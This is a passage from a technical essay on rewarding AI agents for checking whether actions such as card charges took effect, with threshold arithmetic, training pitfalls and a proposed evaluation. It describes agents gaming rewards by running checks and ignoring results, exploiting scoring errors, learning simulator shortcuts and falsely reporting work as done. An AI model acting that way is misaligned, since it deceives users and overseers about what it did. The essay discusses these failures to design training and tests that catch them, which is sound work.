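A reward for admitting failure can encourage an agent to give up too soon. Chen and colleagues left out a reward for stopping for this reason, so their agent earned nothing for stopping correctly when a task was impossible. A balanced reward would pay most for finished work, less for an honest "unknown", and deduct points for a false "done". Suppose these are worth 1, 0.3 and −1 points. An agent that believes with probability *p* that the charge is right does better to report "done" only if

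*p − (1 − p) > 0.3*

which means that *p* is above 65 percent. To raise this threshold to 95 percent, the trainer would have to deduct 13 points for a false "done". These numbers are invented, but any such reward sets a threshold, so the trainer should choose it deliberately.

### How the training could go wrong

If training rewards an agent for each check, the agent can earn reward by running checks and ignoring the results. *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* (2026) examined models trained to zoom in on parts of an image, and it shows that counting tool uses can reveal little about whether they help. One model answered 370 questions wrong both before training, without the tool, and after training, with it. The trained model did not zoom in on 271 of these questions. It zoomed in on the other 99, but often chose the wrong part of the image or made little use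 of what it saw.

It is safer to reward an agent only for the final outcome, and to train it on pairs of scenarios that differ only in whether an action, such as charging a customer's card, went through. An agent that ignores the result of its check will do the same thing in both scenarios, so it will fail in one of them.

Agents may also check too much or find faults that are not there. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026), six models detected 91.3 percent of failures that came with an error message and 58.8 percent of those that came with a plausible wrong value. They also reported a problem in 26.8 percent of trials without any fault. Training agents to detect more of the plausible wrong values could easily increase these false alarms too, and an agent that mistakes a successful charge for a failed one may send it again.

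Frequent faults in training also encourage agents to check too often. An agent trained where 1 in 5 acknowledgements gets lost will learn that checking every action is worthwhile, although it isn't when only 1 in 200 gets lost. The trainer can keep faults frequent, so the agent gets plenty of practice, and weight the runs so that the average reward matches the lower rate. If each run contains one action, runs with a fault would get a weight of 0.025 and the others about 1.24.

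A model may also learn patterns specific to its simulator. Chen and colleagues never let a random fault affect the same tool more than twice in a row, so the third attempt always worked unless the tool was blocked for the whole task. An agent could learn to simply try three times. In LIMBO's simpler version of a late commit, the first request always takes effect after 90 seconds, so a model trained there might learn to wait two minutes and then retry with confidence. That strategy would fail with a service whose delays last an hour.

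Errors in the scoring program are another danger. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, warns that the agent will exploit any such error by taking real actions. It recommends that the program check whether the goal itself was met and that training stay inside an isolated test system.

### A test for a trained model

A useful evaluation would test a model on unfamiliar tools to show whether it has learned to check effects or only to handle the tools it practiced with. For example, a model trained on billing, email and support tickets could be tested on payroll, hotel bookings and deliveries. The new tools should differ in their rules as well as their names, with some accepting idempotency keys, some returning old data and some offering no way to check.

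| Part of the test | What the model faces | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Matched worlds | The same timeout when the action never ran, ran, or is still in progress | Duplicates and omissions |
| Hidden faults | A success reply after an action ran twice or only in part | False reports and use of keys |
| Long shifts | 2,000 actions with about ten faults | Needless checks, false alarms and lapses over time |
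| Changed simulator | New delays, error messages and limits on repeated faults | Habits learned from the practice tools |

The matched worlds have to force a fault in every run. If a model causes no duplicates in 300 independent runs, we can be 95 percent confident that its true rate is below 1 percent. If faults weren't forced and occurred in 1 of every 200 actions, collecting 300 of them would take about 60,000 actions. Runs with the same tool are not fully independent, so ten runs with each of 30 tools would be more informative than 100 runs with each of three. The long shifts are still necessary, because a model that expects a fault every time may behave differently when faults are rare.

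Duplicates, omissions and false reports should be scored separately. An agent that never retries causes few duplicates but leaves work undone, and one that always answers "unknown" makes no false claims but gives the user no useful information. Any claim that contradicts the ledger should count as a false report, and so should any check the agent says it made but did not. The results should also separate mistakes the agent could not have known about from claims that its own record contradicts.

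Developers should run the same test on the model before and after training, with and without an instruction to perform each action exactly once. They should also test the untrained model with a software guard, since training is hard to justify if a few hundred lines of code work as well. Before the test, they should define success, for example as half as many duplicate actions on the new tools and an increase in omissions of at most one percentage point.

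Finally, the test needs to compare each score with the best any agent could achieve, so that unavoidable duplicates do not count as a failure to learn.
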